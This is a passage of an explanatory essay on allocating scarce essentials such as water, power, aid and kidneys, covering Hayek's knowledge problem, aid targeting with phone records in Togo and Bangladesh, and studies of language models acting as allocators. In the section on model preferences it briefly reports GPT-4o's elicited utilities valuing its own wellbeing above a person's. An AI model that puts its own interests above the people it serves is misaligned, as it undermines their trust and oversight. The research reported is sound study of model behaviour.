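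A guaranteed minimum works sooner and doesn't depend on the size of the majority. With a minimum of 45, the allocator has to stop after twenty-five of these decisions. It doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity or religion to apply the minimum, which protects individuals. But the community could stay at 45 forever while everyone else stayed at 70, and the guarantee is no use if a shortage is too severe for the allocator to bring everyone up to the minimum.

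Rights can rule out a decision however much others would gain from it. A right not to lose money because of one's nationality would have forbidden the Dutch risk factor even if it had made the model more accurate. Amnesty International wants a ban on using data about nationality and ethnicity, or proxies for them, in risk scores for fraud or crime. Rights against discrimination cover only certain reasons for losing out, so a community that loses because of where its pipes run may have no such right to appeal to. To use these rights, people must also be able to find out what happened to them. The Netherlands had already accepted treaties against discrimination when its tax authorities began using the model.

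Group weights make gains and losses to members of a particular group count for more. In the example, the allocator would have to count the community's losses about twice as much as other people's to reject the first decision. If the gain to everyone else were ten times larger, the weight would have to be about 20. A fixed weight therefore stops protecting a minority once the majority's total gain is large enough, which happens sooner when the majority is larger. Weights can also give two people with equal needs different priority because only one of them belongs to the group.

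Reserving a share of the supply avoids the problem of a growing majority, and the liver scheme does this with a lottery. Some patients have a "variant syndrome", such as unbearable itching, which can ruin a patient's life without being immediately life-threatening, so a score based only on survival would probably rank many of them low. For each liver that reaches this stage, the software therefore selects the main list with a 90 percent chance and the variant list with a 10 percent chance. The variant list puts the longest-waiting patient first. NHS Blood and Transplant bases the 10 percent on the share of new patients who have these syndromes.

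The draw has worked as designed. Over seven and a half years, it sent 491 of 4,910 livers, exactly 10 percent, to the variant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Surgeons transplanted 209 livers through that list and 2,389 through the main one, so patients on the variant list received about 8 percent of the transplants.

A reserved share helps only people on the right list. PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease PSC, says its members also suffer badly in ways the score doesn't measure. The official review recommends merging the lists into one system that counts quality of life and gives extra points for certain diagnoses. That would replace the reserved share with something like group weights. It could reach more suffering patients, but the variant patients would lose their guarantee and depend on someone setting the points high enough.

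For essentials such as water, a guaranteed minimum seems the most important protection, because it works even when nobody has noticed that a group is losing. Above the minimum, an allocator can protect a minority from steady losses only if someone tracks who loses across decisions. For an ethnic minority, that may mean recording people's ethnicity, which should not affect their benefits. A directing body could let auditors see this information while keeping it out of the allocator's decisions, but the community would have to trust that it stayed out.

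## What a central allocator can know about people's needs

To help the worst off, an allocator has to keep track of who they are, because this changes. A household that could manage without power last month may now need it for a breathing machine. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that no central body can keep up with such facts. He was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but much of what he wrote also applies to a single utility.

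### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind could know everything about what people want and what resources exist. If one could, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Different people hold different pieces of it, and it changes daily. Statistics can't convey it to a central planner, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important to the decision.

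Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning the people who have it can't fully put it into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and way of speaking that something is wrong, but can't list the cues.

Hayek concludes that people on the spot should make the decisions. They still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and he thinks they learn it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, even though hardly any of them know, or need to know, about the mine.

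Prices indicate scarcity better than need, because what people will pay depends on how rich they are. If a rich household will pay $3 for a bucket of water to top up its pool, and a poor one can afford only $1 for a bucket to drink, the water goes to the pool. A water authority could instead give everyone the same number of water tokens and let people trade them, which would keep the price signal and remove much of the advantage of wealth. But someone on home dialysis needs far more water than an equal ration, so the authority would still have to find that person or leave them to buy tokens from their neighbours.

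### Calculating a plan and getting the inputs

Soviet planners tried to match production to demand by hand, which took months. *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) writes their problem as x = Ax + d, where x is how much of each product to make, A is how much of each product is needed to make one unit of the others, and d is how much of each product people want. Suppose each unit of water takes 0.2 units of electricity to pump, and each unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of water to cool the power station. If households want 100 units of each, a region has to produce about 112 units of water and 122 of electricity.

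Samothrakis argues that computing power is no longer the obstacle, since modern software can find approximate solutions to enormous allocation problems. Getting accurate inputs is harder. For example, if a region's households want 120 units of water, the region needs about 133 units of water and 127 of electricity, but a program given a figure of 100 will calculate 112 and 122. The tables used in the calculation also describe a past economy, so Samothrakis remarks that a planner who relied on tables from 2023 would at best have a perfect 2023 economy in 2030.

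A central planner can calculate prices from the plan itself. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited inputs. It gives each scarce input a shadow price, which shows how much better the plan would do with one more unit. If a tank of water has a shadow price of 3, a factory manager should stop any use that adds less than 3 per tank, and can do so without seeing the rest of the plan. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, finds it ironic that Kantorovich, whose method can serve government planners, is also credited with showing that the most efficient production is decentralised. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would need numbers like these. An AI could therefore set prices and let local managers respond, but its prices would be only as good as its information about needs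 and costs.

### Could AI collect local knowledge?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning because it can turn local knowledge into data that a central office can store and copy, and because it lets the office process much more data at once.

One model compares ownership by a headquarters with ownership by local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Central ownership lets headquarters coordinate the cafés, which makes each manager's effort λ times as productive. But managers work harder under local ownership, because they could keep a share α of their productivity if they fell out with headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to do better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If managers could keep a fifth of their productivity, coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as productive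 to guarantee this.

Central ownership has the advantage of coordination only if headquarters can acquire what the managers know. If a manager can't pass on her understanding of local tastes, headquarters gains nothing from owning her ovens without her, and local ownership is better, as Hayek thought. Once AI can record that understanding, central ownership regains its advantage.

Processing capacity matters in a similar way. If headquarters can keep track of only K out of N cafés, central ownership is sure to win when

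λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can follow 50 of them, but only 1.2 if it can follow them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to a similar case from before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model compares arrangements by how much value they produce, but an allocator of essentials also has to know who needs what. Retailers learn what people want from what they buy, whereas an authority that gives water away sees only how much people take when it is free. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI does worse on rare cases with little data, though they expect this weakness to shrink. Misjudging a few unusual customers does a café chain little harm, but a household with an unusual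 need may have the strongest claim to help.

### Knowledge that comes from choosing

A deeper objection is that some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people make choices. Cosmos Institute cites the Walkman, the portable cassette player Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but people came to want one partly because it existed. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) argues that people likewise don't know which jobs they prefer until they consider the options. Boettke and Candela (2023) conclude that better computing cannot replace the discoveries competition produces.

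The law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star, because adequate data didn't exist.

None of this proves planning is impossible. Martinelli (2024) thinks, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, that neither Hayek nor his ally Ludwig von Mises gave a conclusive argument that it is. Experiments haven't settled the matter either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares central planning with planning by several separate centres, but does not yet include a problem that requires the planners to discover something.

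The objection is strong for new products and much weaker for essentials, because an allocator doesn't need a market to know that people die without water. It still has some force when an allocator has to ration essentials. A family may not know whether it would rather keep its heater or its freezer running until it has to choose. If the utility gave each home a fixed number of hours of power and let the family decide when to use them, the family could find out what it preferred, and the utility would learn something from its choices. This is less efficient for the grid than a central schedule, but the utility doesn't have to guess what each family prefers.

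### Overstating need

The simplest way to learn about local needs is to ask people, but they have a reason to exaggerate if they expect that reporting more need will bring more help. Suppose two districts each need 60 units of water and the authority has 90. It divides the water in proportion to reported need, so honest reports give each district 45. If North's officials report 90 instead of 60, North gets 54 and South gets 36. South's officials can then report 90 too, which returns both districts to 45. But the authority now believes the region is 90 units short when it is 30 short, and may build more reservoir capacity than the region needs.

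Audits deter lying only if the penalty is large enough. North gains 9 units by lying. Suppose an audit would catch the lie one time in ten, and North would then get its honest share of 45 units minus a fine. The fine would have to be more than 81 units, nearly twice that share, for North to do worse on average by lying. If audits caught one lie in four, a fine of just over 27 units would be enough. AI could help a lot with catching lies, for instance by comparing a district's report with its water meters.

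The authority could also remove the incentive to lie by giving each district whatever it asks for up to a common cap, set so that the allocations use up the supply. If North needs 30 and South needs 80, North gets 30 and South gets 60. South gains nothing by asking for 100, and North has no use for extra water as long as it can't store or sell it. But this rule gives less weight to need. If North needed 60 and South 120, each would get 45.

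### How people adapt to a proxy

When an allocator can't trust what people report about their needs, it can use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one it can't observe. Some proxies are biased from the start, as healthcare costs were when American hospitals used them to measure patients' needs. Others work well at first but become less reliable once people learn that the allocator uses them as targets. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

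A proxy for poverty gets worse when people adapt to it, because those best able to adapt are often not the poorest. For example, a programme might pay $20 a month to anyone who spends less than $2 a month on phone calls. At first, low spending is a fair sign of poverty. Then someone who spends $5 starts making most of their calls on a relative's phone and qualifies. Someone who already spends $1 has nothing to adjust, and may lose their place because the budget is limited.

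Adapting can also harm the people who do it. Indonesia's government gave poor households cash to make up for cuts in fuel subsidies. According to an article on the development blog Devpolicy, formal employment fell by around 8 percent and total employment by about 2 percent in the first year after the later rounds, though the effects didn't last. Few people seem to have left formal jobs, but recipients became less likely to take them. The likely reason is that the government ranked households partly by employment status, so people feared losing future help if they took a formal job. In Uruguay, where eligibility depended explicitly on registered earnings, formal employment also fell.

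A complicated model is harder to game than a spending limit, because nobody knows exactly what it rewards. But people who don't know what counts against them may avoid anything that could, including a better job. According to Devpolicy's article, researchers know little about which effect is stronger. Keeping the rules secret also prevents people from challenging them.

### Phone records in Togo

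Togo's government has tested how well an AI can identify poor people from indirect evidence. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, which paid people about $10 every two weeks by mobile phone during the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. When it expanded the program to the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas, it had enough money to pay 29 percent of the people who registered.

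*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped Togo's government choose who would receive aid. The researchers already had estimates of each canton's wealth from satellite images. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers and trained a model to predict subscribers' poverty from their phone records, including when they called, where they were and how they used mobile money. The government used the model's scores to select the poorest subscribers.

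According to the evaluation, this method identified 47 percent of the poorest 29 percent of subscribers. Choosing the poorest prefectures would have identified 39 percent. Choosing the poorest cantons, which are smaller, would have identified 33 percent, hardly better than the 30 percent or so that a lottery would have found. Everyone in these areas lived somewhere poor, so location was little help in determining which of two neighbours was poorer.

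The survey did not measure consumption, so Aiken and colleagues had to judge the phone method against a proxy means test, a formula that predicts consumption from facts such as what a household owns. That formula explains only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption across the country. In a simulated nationwide programme, for which they did have consumption data, the advantage of phone records almost disappeared. Phone records identified 50 percent of the poorest, compared with 48 percent for the canton method and 52 percent for choosing farm workers. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the method lost nearly all the accuracy it had gained over choosing by location.

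All these figures leave out people without phones, who couldn't receive the payments. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 65 percent of people had a phone, including 71 percent of rural men but only 33 percent of rural women. The researchers found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but their test covered only phone users, so it couldn't detect the exclusion of women without phones.

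Other eligible people never registered. About 40 percent of eligible people tried, and 72 percent of those eventually succeeded, after four tries on average. If the poorest registered at the same rate as everyone else, about 40 of every 100 tried, 29 succeeded and 14 received money. A perfect model would have raised the number receiving money from 14 to 29. Making registration easy enough that everyone who tried succeeded would have raised it to about 19 without better prediction, as long as the budget grew to match.

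### Phone records and household surveys in Bangladesh

A later study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), compared phone records with older methods in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh where the charity GiveDirectly was giving about $300 each to 22,000 households. The study measured the consumption of 5,006 households in detail and tested which method best identified the poorest 21 percent. One model used 1,578 statistics about each household's phone use. A proxy means test used 45 facts from a household survey, such as the number of rooms and the roof material. In each neighbourhood, 12 to 25 residents also met and ranked their neighbours.

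| Method | Rural Togo | All of Togo (simulated) | Southern Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Choosing the poorest small areas | 33% | 48% | 24% |
| Phone records | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Household survey | not tested | 63% | 52% |
| Community meeting | not tested | not tested | 26% |

(Share of the poorest people or households that each method identified. The poorest are the bottom 29 percent in Togo and the bottom 21 percent in Bangladesh.)

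In the working paper on this pilot, the household survey found 52 percent of the poorest, a simple index of what households owned found 40 percent, and phone records found 32 percent. These results don't support GiveDirectly's description of phone targeting as having "matched" survey-based methods. The survey result is probably a best case, because the researchers could use any fact that improved the prediction, including ones that people could easily lie about. They also didn't account for people gaming any of the methods.

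The community meetings did badly partly because of how the study defined success. Residents were more likely than either model to choose widows and widowers, even those whose consumption wasn't unusually low. They may have known about hardships that consumption doesn't show, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, or they may have thought the widowed deserve help for other reasons. In a later survey, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one. This comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers had told residents almost nothing about how the phone method worked and the two methods gave out very different sums.

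### Better prediction or more money

Accuracy costs money that could have gone to recipients. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues estimate that screening 100,000 households would cost about $178,000 with the household survey and $47,000 with phone records. From a budget of $5 million, that leaves $229 for each recipient with the survey or $236 with phone records. The survey is worth the extra cost because it directs the money much better. In Togo, where surveys cost more and phone records worked better, phone records came out slightly ahead. The researchers estimate that 66 of 95 countries have aid budgets large enough for the survey to be the better choice under both the Bangladesh and Togo assumptions, while phone records are the better choice under both in only 10.

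Better prediction also can't make up for too small a budget. In the areas where Novissi expanded, 76 percent of the people surveyed were below the international poverty line, but the program had money for only 29 percent. Even with a perfect model, it would have left out more than 60 percent of the poor.

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle observe that universal programmes, the obvious alternative to targeting, are excellent at reaching the poorest but also help many people who don't need it. Gelders, who works for a consultancy that favours universal schemes, cites their research on nine African countries as evidence that more sophisticated targeting models do little better than simple ones.

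The choice between paying everyone and targeting the poorest depends partly on how an allocator weighs gains across people. Suppose Togo has $4 million for 154,238 registered people, the figures that Aiken and colleagues use. A universal payment gives each person about $26, and the poorest 29 percent receive $1.16 million in total. Targeting by phone records gives each person selected about $89, and the poorest 29 percent receive $1.88 million in total, but more than half of that group get nothing. Aiken and colleagues assume that money matters more to people who have less, add up everyone's welfare, and find that well-designed targeting beats the universal payment. Under maximin, which ranks allocations by how the worst-off person fares, the universal payment wins if targeting misses the poorest person, who would otherwise get $26.

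The most deprived people are also not always those whom help would benefit most. In a study of a charity's cash transfers in Kenya, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) found that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was generally a poor way to raise welfare, even for a planner who cared a great deal about the worst off. An allocator that could predict need perfectly would therefore still have to predict the effects of helping.

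Universal provision makes most sense for things that everyone needs in similar amounts. A water authority that guarantees everyone 50 litres a day doesn't have to predict how much each person needs, and people have no reason to exaggerate. Prediction is more valuable when need is rare and the resource can't be spread thinly. Giving every home a few minutes of battery power would be useless to someone who needs a breathing machine all night. An authority could therefore guarantee everyone a minimum and carefully assess only the people who need more. Some assessments would still be wrong, but nobody would lose their minimum as a result.

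### The privacy cost of measuring need

The programme in Togo was to pay 60,000 people. To choose them, the researchers analysed records from both of the country's phone networks, covering 5.83 million subscribers, or nearly a hundred subscribers for every recipient. The records listed whom each subscriber called or texted, when, through which cell tower, and how much mobile money they sent. A government could use the same information to find out who attended a protest or who talks to a journalist.

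The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and stored the data on secure servers, but they acknowledge that others can often still identify some of the people in such data. They asked the people they surveyed for consent before linking their answers to their phone records, but the other subscribers gave no such consent. The Bangladesh study protected people better, because it used records only from households that agreed, and phone company staff calculated the statistics so that the researchers never saw the raw records. This would be harder to do in a national programme, which would need records from everyone it screened. Consent also means less when a poor family that refuses loses its chance of $300.

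Collecting less data can make the method almost useless. When Aiken and colleagues used only people's spending on calls and texts in rural Togo, they identified 32 percent of the poorest, hardly more than a lottery would. Other sources of data can also be intrusive, such as South Africa's automated checks on applicants' bank accounts. People who distrust the government may stay out of a programme to avoid being watched, so more surveillance could leave an allocator knowing less about some of the people who most need help.

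Using the local knowledge that Hayek valued can sometimes be less intrusive than collecting data centrally. To find homes with breathing machines, a utility could analyse every home's electricity use minute by minute, which would also reveal when people sleep and when they go out. Or it could ask doctors to register patients who use the machines and agree to be listed. The register would expose far fewer people, but it would miss anyone who doesn't have a doctor.

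## How today's AI models allocate when tested

An allocator that knew everyone's needs would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Developers don't write these weights into a large language model, so researchers infer them from its choices. In simulations and hypothetical questions, they have had models share out paid work, choose between lives in different countries, and decide who gets a kidney or a place in long-term housing.

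### Sharing out paid work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models as allocators. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned tasks, one at a time, to 12 members of a team. The tasks were maths problems and questions that required combining several facts. If a member failed a task, the mayor could reassign it. Members earned a commission for each task they received, whether or not they solved it, so the researchers measured each member's welfare by the number of tasks they received.

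The 12 members were smaller language models of very different ability. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same few members kept doing best. Giving those members all the work produced more solutions using less computing time, while spreading the work gave every member an income.

To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which adds up the gaps between every pair of members and scales the result so that 0 means everyone has the same. If n members receive x₁, x₂, … xₙ tasks and the average is m, then

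Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²m)

Suppose four members receive 11, 3, 3 and 3 tasks. Three pairs differ by 8, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences total 48. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 5 gives a Gini of 0.3. If k of 12 members share all the work equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini is 1 − k/12.

An allocator's score was (1 − Gini) × return, where return is the number of tasks solved divided by the computing cost. The researchers also scored some simple rules.

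| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
| Rule: the members with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.24 |
| Best model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| Worst model (GPT-5-High) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 17.97 |
| Rule: any of the six members with the best returns | 0.534 | 34.3 | 17.01 |

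(The scores don't exactly equal the products of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over 63 sets of tasks.)

A simple fairness rule and a simple efficiency rule each beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. The simple rule in the last row did worse than every model, so simplicity alone doesn't explain these results.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation, but their test doesn't support that label. A utilitarian maximises total welfare, which in this town consists of commissions, and moving a commission from one member to another doesn't change how many there are. If a commission matters more to someone who has had few, as money usually does, a utilitarian would spread the work widely. Return measures how much the town gets for its spending. A utilitarian would care about it only if the finished tasks benefited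 somebody, and the mayor's instructions mentioned no such benefit.

The models were also not especially good at maximising return. The highest return was 69.5, a little over half of what the efficiency rule achieved. One reason is that many models relied too heavily on the members' results on standard AI tests, which the models saw before the first task. The number of tasks Grok-4 gave each member had a correlation of 0.88 with those results and only 0.26 with the members' returns. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. A housing office that kept favouring applicants with impressive records, whatever happened afterwards, would likewise distribute homes unequally without using them efficiently.

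The test results may also have shown the models that the "members" were software, which would have given them little reason to treat a commission as anyone's welfare. The instructions in effect called for a "fair and efficient" allocation without specifying how much efficiency to give up for fairness, so a model that compromised between the two was arguably following them.

The models' allocations changed with their instructions. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for high inequality raised 1 − Gini by 0.08 on average and lowered return by about 6. For Claude Sonnet 4, 1 − Gini rose by about 0.23. Limiting models to one sentence of reasoning made the allocation more unequal for eight of the nine models tested, although return rose for only five of them.

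A directing body therefore shouldn't leave the balance between fairness and efficiency to a model's default. It could state the balance in the instructions. A safer design might use the language model to read applications and a fixed rule in ordinary software to make the allocation, because the rule would give the same answer however long the model reasoned.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known findings about how models value people come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They calculated exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as worth one life in another. To do this, they described two states of the world and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". In one set of questions, the options were different numbers of lives in different countries. The researchers asked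 each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

They then converted the choices into utilities. Their method assumes that each outcome x has an average utility μₓ, with random variation of size σₓ around it. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If μₓ is higher by one unit of the combined variation, the model picks x about 84 percent of the time. A computer finds the values of μ and σ that fit the choices best.

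Finally, the researchers fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's choices implied roughly this rate. They also implied a lower value for American lives than for Chinese ones, a lower value for Chinese lives than for Pakistani ones, and a higher value for GPT-4o's own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American.

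The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to a. If a were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would make one Japanese life worth about 100 American ones. A model with a mild preference for one country can therefore end up with an extreme exchange rate if the number of lives has little effect on its choices.

Forcing the model to choose also affects the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries but let it answer on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking reappeared. Similarly, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models that could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" did so for between 48 and 100 percent of questions about their stated preferences.

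A bias that appears only when a model is forced to choose still matters, because an allocator sometimes faces a forced choice. If two patients need one ventilator, a model that calls their lives equal but always picks the same nationality is discriminating. GPT-4o might also answer "no preference" about nationality only because it was trained to. A better test would let the model save five Americans, save one Japanese person or toss a coin. A model that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the Japanese person, whereas one that valued everyone equally would save the five Americans. Khan and colleagues did not calculate exchange rates, so their result casts doubt on the ten-to-one figure but does not provide another.

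### The same choice in a different task

A deployed model would make its choices while doing a job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the job affects those choices, using over 1.2 million choices from five models. In some questions, the model had to choose between two options to complete a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In others, it had no stated task. One experiment compared countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Another used 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven regions, gaining or owing money, saving animals and stopping the AI's own shutdown.

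To compare contexts, the researchers gave "no change" a utility of zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For example, if preventing a death has a utility of 4 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2 when the model is writing a news article, the ratio is 2. If the utilities are 4 and 0.8 when it is writing a Reddit post, the ratio is 5, which is 2.5 times as large. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

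That figure covers outcomes of every kind and is based on direct comparisons of utilities, not on how many lives in one country equal one in another, so it doesn't show that the ten-to-one rate would become four to one or twenty-five to one. It also uses the two most different contexts for each pair, while the typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. When the researchers compared lives with $1 million, the median factor was 1.84. Some pairs shifted by a factor of more than 38, but ratios are unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

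The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The order was less stable among similar outcomes, such as deaths in different regions. For the Qwen model, the correlation between the two most different rankings of the human-life outcomes was only 0.42. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

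Random noise doesn't explain these shifts. In the experiment on countries, changing the task significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37 percent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10 percent.

Part of what Mazeika and colleagues found still holds: models do make orderly choices, and those choices can favour some nationalities when a model has to pick. But the exact exchange rate seems to reflect the task the model is doing more than a fixed property of the model. This makes testing harder for a directing body. A utility might ask a model plain questions about who matters most, find the answers acceptable, and then get different priorities when the model drafts a schedule of power cuts.

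A model with orderly choices also may not work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out how seven models ranked outcomes, then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models, acting as judges, preferred work written for a highly ranked outcome over work written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, the judges preferred work by models that had been urged to do well over work by models that hadn't 76.8 percent of the time.

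This is good evidence that the rankings don't motivate models the way a bonus motivates an employee. It is less reassuring about allocation, because an allocator's job is to choose between outcomes, and a biased choice does harm with or without a motive behind it. The result also suggests why threats made the mayors in the earlier experiment share out work more equally. The models probably weren't afraid of a penalty but inferred from the threat what the researchers wanted.

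### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared models' choices with people's. They used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study, with each patient described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In nine pairs the patients differed in only one of these, and the other five involved a trade-off. Each model answered all 14 questions 60 times.

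The models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. But when patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o chose the one with more and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. About 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority choice. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24 percent (2 of 840 answers, for Llama-3.3-70B) to 6.19 percent. When they could also choose to flip a coin, people did so fairly often, but models rarely did.

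Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people's answers with one model's repeated answers, even though one person might be just as consistent, because a hospital that deployed a model would use the same one for every case. If 60 percent of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients and 40 percent to the older, the model could choose the younger every time. Treating like cases alike is a virtue in an allocator, but the argument for lotteries is strongest in close cases.

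In a further test, the researchers described eight kinds of patient who differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer, and asked 289 people and several models to choose between every pair. People generally put age first, but they might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient, and Llama-3.3-70B always chose the lighter drinker. These models gave one factor absolute priority over the other two, much as maximin gives absolute priority to the worst off.

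Training can bring models' decisions closer to people's. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58 percent of the same people's other decisions before training and 77 percent afterwards. A decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no tests, reached 78 percent. So for cases with three facts about each patient, a hospital could match the language model's accuracy with a program short enough for people to read and debate.

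Training was less effective at teaching the models when to choose a coin flip. They began to choose it, but still failed to do so in over 75 percent of the cases where people had.

### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) tested models on a decision that caseworkers make every day. In the first part of the study, models chose which of two households should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term place with support, and which should get emergency shelter. The ten pairs of households were based on records from St. Louis, and each of the eight models judged every pair ten times. An earlier study had asked 458 members of the public about the same pairs.

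The models behaved much like the public. When they were given only facts such as income, disability and family size, they usually repeated their answer for a given pair of households but followed no clear principle from one pair to the next. When they were given only predictions of how likely each household was to become homeless again, each model followed one principle consistently. Seven of the eight favoured the household at lower risk, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the one at higher risk.

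Most of the models therefore didn't follow the services' own principle of helping the most vulnerable first. The models' instructions mentioned need but didn't explain how to rank it. A caseworker would have learned the policy in training, whereas a model has to get it from its instructions.

The second part used real questionnaires of 25 to 54 questions each from 1,584 households. To keep the answers confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. They chose a Llama model and a DeepSeek model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of the time. Each model compared many pairs of households, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The researchers repeated the process to see whether the ranking stayed the same.

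| Households | Llama, first and second ranking | DeepSeek, first and second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

(Correlations between two rankings of the same households by the same model. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0.)

The two DeepSeek rankings of young people had almost nothing in common, so a teenager near the top of one could have been near the bottom of the other with the same answers. An allocator that ranks the same people so inconsistently fails by any standard, unless it is openly running a lottery. The models' rankings also bore little relation to the two scoring systems used in St. Louis, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Those systems are a weak standard, though, because they were poor at predicting which families and young people caseworkers would help.

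It isn't clear why these models were erratic when the kidney models were uniform. The cause may be that they were small, or that they had to weigh dozens of answers instead of three facts. The study can't show which, because no large model was tested on the real questionnaires. If the questionnaires' length and messiness caused the problem, short test cases make models look more dependable than they would be in a housing office. A city could find out by testing a large model on real questionnaires, using its own secure computers to avoid sending residents' medical and criminal histories to an AI company.

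### Blame and lotteries

Newer work complicates the finding that models rarely leave a decision to chance. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models considered two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet. They assessed how responsible that patient was and then chose who should get the kidney, with random selection as an option.

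Models and people rated responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random and wrote that it was unfair to decide based on behaviour. Extended reasoning brought most models' responsibility ratings closer to people's but, if anything, made the models more likely to choose at random.

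In the earlier kidney study, by contrast, models favoured lighter drinkers and hardly ever flipped a coin. The two studies used different sets of models and different wording, and either may explain part of the difference. Hosseini and colleagues described a hospital giving the kidney to one patient because of the other's "negative attribute", which makes the possible discrimination obvious. The earlier study listed drinking alongside age and dependents. A model might therefore refuse to penalise drinkers when someone raises the ethical question, but penalise them when their drinking is one line in a medical file, which is what hospitals would mostly be using.

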